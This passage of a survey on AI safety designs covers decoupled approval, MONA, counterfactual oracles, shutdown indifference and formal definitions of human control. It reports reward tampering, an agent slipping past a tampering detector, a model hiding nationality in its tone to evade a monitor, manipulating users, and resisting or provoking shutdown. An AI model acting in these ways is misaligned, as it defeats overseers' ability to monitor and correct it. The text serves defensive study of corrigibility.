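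*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) introduces *decoupled approval* to address tampering with feedback. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. In ordinary training, the agent gets a rating for the action it just took, so an action that corrupts the rating can reinforce itself. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π, carries out one, and asks for a rating of the other, k.

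Suppose that tampering adds an amount c to the rating, whichever action the agent has asked about. In state s, the agent observes δ(s, k) + c, where δ is the true rating. The standard policy-gradient method multiplies this by ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. Since the agent drew k independently of the action that caused the tampering, c changes the average update by

E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0,

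because the second factor is always zero. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average update. The proof does not cover tampering that raises some ratings more than others, and Uesato and colleagues accept that many realistic kinds do.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples and the distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback. An agent tampers if it moves the blocks enough to change the feedback substantially.

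| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so 6% is probably about how often agents disturb them by accident. The agent with the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time without setting it off. (The results are averages of two training runs. The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, and a human supervisor would make more mistakes.)

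Farquhar and colleagues interpret decoupled approval as using the agent's own policy as the default policy, with the delicate state coming from a different sample, which is the independent draw described above. The agent never has to work out what its rating would have been without tampering. *Counterfactual oracles*, covered in the next section, separate actions from feedback in a similar way.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", blocks more paths at once. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues presented it in *MONA* (2025) as a defence against plans in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later. Training optimises each step only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. The graph criterion alone is enough to prove this. The agent can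 still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but too easy. The resulting agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the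 applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score barely changed. In the third experiment, a simple grid world, the ordinary agent blocked a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, and the MONA agent did not.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make. The agent learned to pass hints to the frozen copy, and nationality affected decisions again. Approval must therefore be a forecast of how useful a step will be, which is a rung-two judgement, and must not depend on what the step led to. One drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. MONA also does not prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that just outputs the expected answers.

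### Side effects without an incentive

An agent may change something it has no incentive to change. The definition of an instrumental control incentive does not cover side effects, and Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might affect a variable in the same way even if the agent has no incentive to affect it.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated recommender system, adapted from work by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learn to predict what each user will click on, and the best networks periodically replace the worst. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. This selection favours networks whose users have become easier to predict. The designers treat preferences as delicate but allow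 the system to build loyalty by giving good recommendations.

The path-specific versions calculate the score for this selection differently, using users' original preferences, preferences forecast by a simple rule, or the preferences a random recommender would have produced. Over 100 runs of each method, all three reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with the random recommender slightly ahead. They had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on changes in loyalty, and added less than 15% to training time. The cruder methods did almost as well, which supports using a rung-two approximation, at least in this simulation.

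But none of the methods stopped the drift. Preferences changed somewhat even when the system chose articles at random, because in this simulation people come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations increased the drift because they kept showing users the same topics.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. A puzzle box is stable because it opens easily for someone who knows where to press but rarely by accident. The code that computes a reward may be stable, and so may political beliefs that already withstand pressure from many sides. But if the articles that most interest a user also happen to radicalise him, a recommender that only tries to interest him will still radicalise him. One such example can show that a state is unstable, but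 it is hard to prove that a state is stable.

A trial can check for some of these side effects by comparing the opinions of users who get the new system with those of users who get the default. This measures an interventional quantity, so it can miss changes that cancel out across users, although recording opinions beforehand would reveal some of them. Penalising the agent for any drift that the trial finds would make its reward depend on opinions again. The agent could then gain by keeping users from changing their minds, even when they would have done so on their own.

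## Corrigibility: unread answers and accepted shutdown

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or turn it off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
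- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

An agent can therefore fail by ignoring an instruction or by influencing which instruction people give. Several designs that try to remove the incentives to do either have "counterfactual" in their names, but most need only interventional quantities.

### Predictions that make themselves true

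Even a system that only answers questions can influence people, because they act on its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system rewarded for predicting share prices correctly. If traders trust it, a prediction that a company will be worthless in a week may bankrupt the company, and the system then gets full reward.

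Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a question-answering system of this kind an oracle. As a worst case, they assume that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release brings the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to seek release, along with any incentive to answer well.

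Their *counterfactual oracle* avoids this problem by separating the answers people read from those that earn reward. With a small probability, a random device hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

Let F be the number in question, such as a company's profit, and let o be the oracle's answer. Write E for the event that the device hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, and let I_E be 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

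I_E · S(F, o),

where S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the best answer is the average value of F. One such rule is S(F, o) = −(F − o)². The expected reward is then

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E] = −P(E) · (Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²).

When E happens nobody reads the answer, so neither the variance of F nor its average depends on o. The oracle can change only the last square, which it reduces to zero by answering

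o = E[F | E].

The oracle gains nothing by giving an answer that would persuade people to release it, because people read its answers only when its reward is 0.

E[F | E] looks like a rung-one quantity, but the random device turns it into a rung-two quantity. Write F(hidden) for the value that F would take if nobody read the answer. The hidden cases are a random sample of all cases, so

E[F | E] = E[F(hidden) | E] = E[F(hidden)] = E[F | do(hide the answer)].

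The same holds if we also condition on whatever the oracle knows when it answers. In effect, the designers are running a trial in which the hidden answers are the control group. The oracle only has to predict well when its answer is hidden. It doesn't have to reason about what its answers would have caused, and the designers don't need a structural causal model.

The second step fails if the erasures are not random. If staff hid every answer that looked alarming, for example, the scored cases would be unusual, and the oracle could affect whether it was scored by making its answer sound more or less alarming.

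Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the predicted profit. A small neural network was trained only on cases where nobody read its prediction. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because it was still predicting the profit each company would make if nobody read the prediction.

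For a company that would make 6 without a prediction, three questions have three different answers.

| Question | Profit |
|---|---|
| What will happen if nobody reads a prediction? | 6 |
| What will happen if people read a prediction of 6? | 7.8 |
| Which prediction comes true when people read it? | 10.5 |

The counterfactual oracle answers 6. An oracle rewarded on published predictions would do best by answering 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. All three figures are interventional, and anyone could find them by publishing different predictions and recording the profits. The experiment confirms that training leads to the first figure. The network could only output a number and could not plan an escape, so the experiment does not test whether the design prevents manipulation.

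### The twin-network version

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, in which an actual and a hypothetical world share the same noise. People read the answer in the actual world, but the reward depends on how well it matches the outcome in the hypothetical world, where nobody reads it. The diagram has no path from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence its readers.

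Taken literally, this objective is on rung three, because it depends on what would have happened in this very case if nobody had read the answer. But the oracle has to answer before the outcome occurs, when it can only average over the noise, given what it already knows. Its expected score then depends only on the distribution of F(hidden), not on how the two worlds are related, so the best answer is the same as with random erasures.

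The two versions differ once someone uses evidence about what happened after publication. Suppose an oracle forecasts bank failures. When its forecasts stay hidden, 20% of banks fail, and when they are public, 30% fail. A regulator who dislikes hiding forecasts might want to score the published ones instead. To do that, the regulator would have to work out what would have happened to each bank if the forecasts had stayed hidden, including whether a bank that failed after publication would have failed anyway.

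Between 0 and 20% of all banks would fail in both cases, so the probability that this bank would have failed anyway is between 0 and 2/3. No trial can narrow that range. The probability is 2/3 if publication never saves a bank, but publication might well save some by prompting a rescue. Random erasures avoid the question because they score the oracle on other banks whose forecasts nobody saw.

The twin network is a good way to see why the incentive disappears, but using it to score individual published answers would require knowledge that the random device makes unnecessary.

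### What hiding the answers costs

The oracle learns only from questions whose answers are hidden from people. If the device hides 1% of answers, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves people without an answer more often.

The automatic system must also be able to score the answer while it stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody also tests the treatment during an erasure. If a hospital tried only the treatments that the oracle recommended, it wouldn't test a treatment whose recommendation was hidden, and there would be nothing to score. The scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate, since it is the only one that sees the answer in the scored cases.

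Using several oracles requires more care. If the device hides the first oracle's answer, users may ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle will then learn to predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. If this happens with two oracles and the company that would make 6, and both answers are rarely hidden at once, each oracle's best answer is 4.2 plus 60% of the other's. Both settle on 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was meant to prevent. The right target is E[F | E₁, E₂], the average when both answers are hidden. That is still an interventional quantity, but with independent 1% erasures both answers would be hidden only once in 10,000 questions. Using a single random draw to hide both would be more practical. One oracle can safely answer many questions in the same episode in this respect, as long as the device hides all of its answers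 together.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer, because a series of harmless messages could add up to a dangerous one. Two oracles that each supply half of a message could cause the same problem if neither half can be checked alone. The design does not prevent self-fulfilling answers, so it suits questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

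*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) raises a more basic objection to hidden answers. Once someone has read the answer, the premise that nobody would read it is false, so the oracle has described the wrong world. How much this matters depends on the answer's purpose. A forecast of how many people a flood will kill if nobody acts is useful because its readers can make it false by preventing deaths. A founder who asks whether her company will succeed usually wants a forecast that accounts for her investors reading it too.

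### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a design called Scientist AI, which is meant to keep the more useful question while removing the incentive. Its core is a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. The data distinguish direct observations from people's claims, so that the predictor treats a claim as evidence to explain and does not learn to imitate the person who made it.

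The predictor's training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise or select a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with current frontier models. In its example of how people might use such a predictor, an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer of code decides whether the risks are low enough to go ahead.

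A developer would break the rule even by comparing two finished predictors on the accuracy of their published forecasts and keeping the better one. Outcomes that people observe later can enter the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggested asking how probable an event is, assuming the AI's output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This is the same question the counterfactual oracle answers, but no answers are actually erased. The paper points out that the assumption may contradict the training data, which would make the conditional probability undefined, so any answer could appear valid.

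Bengio and colleagues' 2026 version treats publishing an answer as an intervention. The predictor Q must be able to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where q is an answer that the system might give. Publishing q may change the predictor's beliefs about the future, but not about the past. If the predictor treated its own output as ordinary evidence, it might instead infer that the world was already the kind of world in which that output was correct. An intervention also has a definite meaning in a causal model even if it never happened in the data, though the model may then be wrong about its effects. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small cases to the training data in which predictions do affect outcomes.

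These questions are all on rung two. For the company in the earlier table, the predictor would forecast a profit of 6 if the system published nothing and 7.8 if it published 6. Bengio and colleagues prefer to publish an answer that remains correct once people have read it:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

For the company, that gives 10.5. Their world models are structural causal models, so the predictor could also answer rung-three questions. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that those answers would depend partly on the predictor's prior assumptions. A prior weighted towards short descriptions would presumably give model A of the pill a higher probability than model B, though no trial supports either.

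A system that publishes self-consistent answers may have several to choose from, and it can steer the world by choosing among them. Bengio and colleagues give an extreme example in which a number moves one step left or right at each turn. If the system announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system announces. The system could bring the number to 10 with accurate forecasts by announcing 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

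A fully consequence-invariant predictor could not do this. Its answers must stay the same under any relabelling of the future that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Left and right are interchangeable here, so any pull to the right at position 5 must be matched by an equal pull to the left at position −5. That rules out steering towards 10, but not towards 0, which is the same distance from both sides. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors. They accept that the symmetry is hard to verify from behaviour.

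A separate piece of code, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It may choose between self-consistent answers using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. It also withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a set amount compared with publishing nothing. This check compares two interventional probabilities, so it can miss disasters that publishing causes if publishing also prevents equally many others.

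The safety argument bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar training error, and the second is how much training could increase such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because a serious disaster would require many coordinated errors and consequence-invariant training gives no signal that favours them. They have not measured either number, and they give only a list of requirements for the step that labels the training data. The result is therefore a reason to build and test the design, but it does not show that a trained system would be safe.

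Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice between self-consistent answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. If the oracle announces 10%, her chance becomes 10%, and if it announces 90%, her chance becomes 90%. An answer of 80% is also self-consistent, though a small disturbance would move the probability away from it. Choosing any single answer therefore means deciding her chance of success. Heitzig would instead have the oracle use a fixed rule to report a set of probabilities. It would report the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on that set or on any part of it.

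If the oracle may report only ranges, and people react to a range no more strongly than they would to some value within it, the rule often gives a simple range. One end is what would happen if the oracle said nothing, and the other is the value reached by repeatedly publishing a forecast and correcting it. For the company, the forecasts would run 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report a profit between 6 and 10.5.

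Under the rule, the oracle no longer chooses its answer, but the answer still influences what happens. In a numerical version of the founder's case, she has a 40% chance if the oracle says nothing. The smallest set then includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, so she never learns that a more hopeful answer would also have come true. A variant that includes every self-consistent value gives a range from 10% to 90%, which is fairer but much less informative. Someone still has to choose between the variants, though only once and in public. The reactions to each set are interventional quantities, but Heitzig leaves open how to estimate them for sets that nobody has published.

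### Compensating an agent for shutdown

The problem of influence takes another form when an agent acts in the world. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot earns reward for the time a person spends talking to it. It might shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window if they do.

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, tries to remove the motive by compensating the agent. Let H = 0 if the person requests shutdown and H = 1 if not. The agent has a normal reward R_N and a shutdown reward R_S, which it earns by shutting down properly. If nobody requests shutdown, it gets R_N. If somebody does, it gets R_S plus a compensating term:

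f = E[R_N | H=1] − E[R_S | H=0].

Both averages depend on how the agent behaved before the request. Its expected reward for that earlier behaviour is

P(H=1) · E[R_N | H=1] + P(H=0) · (E[R_S | H=0] + f) = E[R_N | H=1].

The probability of a request cancels out. Suppose the agent earns 10 on average in an uninterrupted conversation and 1 for a proper shutdown. Then f is 9, and the agent expects 10 whether or not a request arrives. Once the request arrives, f is fixed, so the agent can gain only by earning R_S, which means shutting down.

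Calculating the compensating term requires only rung-two knowledge. The developers can make the agent behave in a given way many times, then average R_N over the runs without a request and R_S over the runs with one. The request is evidence from the world in which the agent behaved that way, so conditioning on it does not make this a rung-three question. Giving the agent exactly what it would have received in a particular run, had nobody stopped it, would require rung-three knowledge. The developers could estimate the average of that amount by intercepting some requests at random and letting the agent continue, but they could never observe it for a run that people actually stopped.

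Conditioning on H = 1 causes a different problem. Suppose half of the agent's tasks are easy and earn 10, and half are hard and earn 2. If requests arrive at random, E[R_N | H=1] is 6. If the agent can provoke people into stopping it on the hard tasks, only easy ones remain uninterrupted and the average rises to 10, which gives the agent a reason to get itself shut down. The formula removes the reward for changing how often requests come overall, but not for influencing when they come.

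Carey and Everitt stress another weakness. Because the agent's early behaviour maximises E[R_N | H=1], it plans as if no request will come. It therefore has no reason to maintain a button used only for shutdown, or to avoid building other agents that ignore the button.

*Causal indifference*, from a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, replaces the conditions with interventions. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)].

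Each term describes an experiment in which the developers decide whether a request arrives. The agent no longer gains by provoking requests on hard tasks, because the first term counts all tasks. The second term gives the agent a reason to keep the button working and to make sure its subagents shut down too. The objective is path-specific, like those in the previous section, with the request fixed at each of its two values, so it stays on rung two.

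It still doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people well informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which half of users want the agent to shut down, and will say so unless it manipulates them. Manipulation also earns the agent a little extra reward directly. Agents of both kinds manipulate the user and then obey whatever request they get. The user's expected utility is −1/4, no better than if the agent had shut down. The agent manipulates the user for the extra reward, not to prevent the request. As with the recommender in the previous section, removing the incentive to cause a side effect does not prevent the side effect.

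### Planning in an altered world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, reaches similar designs by changing the world in which the agent plans. The agent learns a model of how its actions affect its surroundings. Its designers then alter the model in a way they know is false. The agent works out the best action in the altered model and takes it in the real world.

To build an agent with a stop button, the designers remove the button's effect from the model the agent plans with. Pressing the button halts the agent in the real world, but in the model the agent carries on after people press it. The agent gains nothing in the model by preventing them from pressing it, so it has no direct reason to try.

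The same method protects a terminal through which people can correct the agent's reward function. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips per step, or spend a step typing in a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 regardless of what it does. An agent that plans with an accurate model types in the new function. Holtman alters the model so that the agent plans as if its current reward function will also apply to all later steps. Typing then gains the agent nothing, and it loses the 10 paperclips it could have made in that step. He reports that this agent behaves exactly like one he had built earlier with a compensating term, but that its safety properties are easier to see.

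Holtman uses "counterfactual" to mean a model that differs from reality, which does not by itself put the model on rung three. He introduces the idea with a game in which a player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die. In the altered game, the red die has a six on every face. He gives 5/6 as the probability that the altered score is higher than the original. That is correct if the green die lands the same way in both games, which is a rung-three assumption. If the dice are rolled separately for each game, the probability is 20/27, or about 74%. His agents never need to make this comparison, because they start from the current state and average over new futures in the altered model alone, which takes only interventional knowledge.

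That knowledge can be hard to get because the real agent halts when someone presses the button, so its records contain no cases in which it carried on afterwards. Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle has the same gap. It hides answers only in the planning model, where people always see a blank screen, so real users still receive every answer. But the model has to predict how people react to a blank screen that they may never have seen. Holtman regards Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a form of exploration that supplies the missing data. He suggests that the data could also come from past cases in which people received an answer to an unrelated question.

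The main objection is that people in the altered model still respond to what the agent does, which can give it indirect reasons to interfere with the button. An agent designed to make paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping. If its model of people is accurate, it may predict that threats work better if it blocks access to the button first. It might also dismantle the terminal for scrap metal, or build a subagent that has no stop button. The alteration can also cause problems. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, the people in the planning model attacked the agent because their terminal did not work, and the agent's plans took these attacks into account.

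Holtman adds other safeguards, including a time limit and a rule that halts the agent if it expects to achieve a suspiciously large amount. That rule can stop the agent before it finishes building a powerful subagent, but it cannot stop a subagent that is already running. He presents the method as a way to reduce particular risks, and says no technique will bring the total risk to zero.

### Defining human control

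Carey and Everitt define control by how the agent and the person behave together, whatever the agent's design. Let S = 0 if the agent and all its subagents shut down, let U be the person's utility, and let U(off) be the utility they would have if the agent shut down. Write k for what the person knows when deciding whether to request shutdown. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

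- Obedience: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, so it always shuts down on request.
- Vigilance: it makes sure that the person requests shutdown whenever E[U | k] < E[U(off) | k], that is, whenever shutting down would be better on average given what they know.
- Caution: E[U(off)] ≥ 0, so people can turn it off without being worse off than some neutral level.

Caution is there because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable, and a sensible person would then never ask it to stop.

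These conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. When shutting down is better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, so E[U] ≥ E[U(off)] ≥ 0.

Every quantity here is interventional. Obedience describes what happens when someone presses the button, even when nobody normally would. Vigilance compares two averages rather than two worlds, and shutting down cannot change what the person already knew. A trial that stopped the agent at random and sorted the results by k could estimate both.

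A second definition, *shutdown alignment*, requires the agent to shut down whenever that would be better given what the person knows, whether or not they ask. This definition also belongs to rung two, but it gives people less control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what it was told. The chatbot shuts down in all the right cases, but it would fail a user who came to care about being obeyed.

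This chatbot lacks *non-obstruction*. An agent is non-obstructive if, under each of a range of changes in what the person wants and how they act on it, the person would do at least as well with the agent as with it shut down. Each condition concerns one altered world at a time, so the conditions are again interventional. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that *preserves vigilance*.

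That last phrase does involve rung three. A change preserves vigilance if the person remains vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before, with the same noise. Suppose people are vigilant in 90% of cases both before and after a change. The change preserves vigilance only if the lapses occur in the same 10% of cases, and no experiment on the two situations could show whether they do. This problem doesn't arise when the agent ensures vigilance in every case to begin with, because preserving vigilance then means leaving everyone vigilant, and a trial can check for lapses. The rung-three condition helps to state the theorem, but an agent doesn't need to know it to be controllable.

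Another rung-three condition appears in their analysis of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. In this approach the agent tries to maximise a person's utility while inferring from the person's behaviour what that utility is. Carey and Everitt show that such an agent is shutdown aligned under several assumptions, one of which is

P(H=0 | U > U(off)) = 0.

In words, the person never requests shutdown when carrying on would have turned out better. This condition compares two outcomes of a single case. It is also hard for anyone to meet, because a person who sensibly stops a machine that has a 60% chance of doing damage will sometimes stop one that would have done none.

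Cooperative agents of this kind can also fail because they are too confident about how people respond. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a user wants one of three actions, and manipulation may shift the user's report from each action to the next. An agent that believes this shift occurs will manipulate the user and then correct for it. If the belief is wrong, the user's expected utility is −2/3. An agent that leaves the user alone and does as it is told gives the user an expected utility of 2/3 whether the belief is right or wrong.

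Shutdown instructability does not quite meet the second requirement of Soares and colleagues, that the agent does not *try* to manipulate anyone. That requirement concerns intention, and testing whether an agent intended an outcome can require rung-three knowledge, as explained in the section on blame. Carey and Everitt prefer a definition based on behaviour, partly because people can test it without access to the agent's internals. However, their definition permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would have no reason to shut it down as long as the overall result was good.

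Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that guarantees shutdown instructability whenever it is achievable, by having the agent maximise its reward subject to the three conditions. The obstacle to using it is knowledge of what people value, rather than counterfactual knowledge, because vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility. Anyone who could write that utility down could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt therefore consider approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. They expect some of these to fall short because their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

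## What an agent can learn from acting, and what its behaviour reveals

Most designs for corrigible agents need interventional knowledge, such as how people react to a published forecast. Several theorems suggest that a capable enough agent will have much of this knowledge anyway, because it could not succeed without it. The theorems do not cover counterfactuals about individual cases, and the agent's behaviour reveals little about its beliefs on such counterfactuals.

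### What adapting to change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions after a wide enough range of changes. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. A forecast usually meets this condition and a medical treatment does not, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
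- No single decision is best in every state of the environment.
- The model's variables include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The agent decides well after any "local intervention", which fixes a variable or remaps its values without regard to the others, and after any random mixture of these. It knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose an agent decides each day whether to close a riverside path. It scores 1 if it closes the path on a day when the path floods or leaves it open on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. An investigator who knows this scoring rule wants to find p, the probability of a flood if someone opens a sluice gate upstream. The agent closes the path when it knows the gate is open, so p must be at least 1/2.

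The investigator then mixes two interventions. With probability q someone opens the gate, and otherwise engineers keep the path dry. The probability of a flood is now qp, so the agent closes the path only if qp is above 1/2. If it switches at q = 0.625, then

p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

Doing the same with the gate shut might give 0.3, which would show that the gate affects flooding. The full proof works backwards from the variables that directly affect utility, and recovers every arrow and probability upstream of utility.

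If the agent's decisions are optimal, this recovers the causal model exactly in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes only the spread of an outcome when the agent cares only about the average. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct model can find good decisions after any of these changes.

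The recovered model is a causal Bayesian network, which is on rung two. It gives the probability of each variable's values for each setting of its direct causes, but does not specify how likely each combination of outcomes is when the same day is considered under different settings. With flood rates of 80% and 30%, the standard bounds imply that opening the gate makes the difference between a flood and a dry path on 50% to 70% of days. The agent closes the path on the same days whichever figure in that range is right.

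In their discussion, Richens and Everitt suggest that capable agents must have learned causal models that can support formal definitions of intent, harm and incentives. That is plausible for definitions that need only interventional knowledge or a causal diagram. But it doesn't follow for counterfactual harm, which needs the joint distribution that their theorem doesn't determine.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. An agent trained only on records of gates and floods might not know which caused which, and it would then fail when someone changed one of them.

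### What pursuing many goals requires

A related theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. Goals are sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy, meaning its choice of action for each goal and history, then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

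√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method again looks for the point where the agent switches. Suppose a robot must commit either to succeeding in at most k of its next 100 attempts to lift a glass or to succeeding in more than k. If it prefers "more than k" for values of k up to about 70 and "at most k" for higher values, its choices imply that an attempt succeeds about 70% of the time.

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of up to 7.5 percentage points in the estimate of a 50% probability. For an accident with a probability of 0.1%, it allows an error of about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable by this measure without accurately estimating how likely a rare disaster is.

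Agents that violate the theorem's assumptions may still encode a good model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. By contrast, a counterpart to the theorem shows that a short-sighted agent's policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state.

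This predictive model can contain less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. To plan, an agent needs to know how its actions change the whole state from one moment to the next. It does not need to know whether one part of the state affects another at the same moment, unless it must cope with outside changes to those parts. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also stress that although the agent's policy encodes a model, this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

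*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends these results to agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. It also covers environments that the agent cannot fully observe, where the agent must remember whatever affects its predictions in order to succeed. It then shows that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities does not, in general, determine how the next states under two different actions are related.

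### Does success leave counterfactual beliefs open?

These theorems support the inference that success at tasks pushes an agent to rung two and no further, but there are exceptions, including one that Nayebi himself notes. If each action in each state always has the same result, an agent that knows the transition probabilities also knows the equations, which determine the answer to every counterfactual.

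Another exception is a task that rewards knowing a counterfactual quantity that an experiment can sample. In the casino example, the gambler wins more by learning how each machine pays out when the gambler was about to play the other one. Park and Lee's agents, which can send different values of a variable to different mechanisms, can also learn some counterfactual quantities by acting.

An agent can also learn about counterfactuals from changes in hidden factors. Suppose a gene determines who recovers in the pill example, and the pill has a small cost. An agent must decide whether to give the pill in a region where 90% of people carry the gene. In model A, 90% recover with or without the pill, so the agent should not give it. In model B, 90% recover with it and only 10% without it, so the agent should give it. To choose well, the agent must find out which model is right. A question can be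 on rung three when the model contains only the pill and recovery, but move to rung two once the gene is included as a variable that can change.

This partly supports an objection in *Causality in the human niche* (2025), which calls the usual separation of the upper two rungs misleading. It argues that any causal model with unobserved terms, including a causal Bayesian network, can answer counterfactual questions by Pearl's three steps. The paper is right that an agent with such a model can compute these answers. But if nothing the agent does or encounters depends on how it has filled in the unobserved terms, it can succeed without filling them in correctly.

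The inference therefore holds for tasks that score an agent on what happened, in environments with some randomness that no experiment or change of circumstances can reveal. These conditions cover most dealings with patients, customers and voters.

### What human text adds

A successful agent may know more than the theorems show it must. Language models learn from accident reports, court rulings, medical case notes and other text that contains many causal explanations and counterfactual judgements. A model could therefore have detailed beliefs about counterfactuals before it takes any action.

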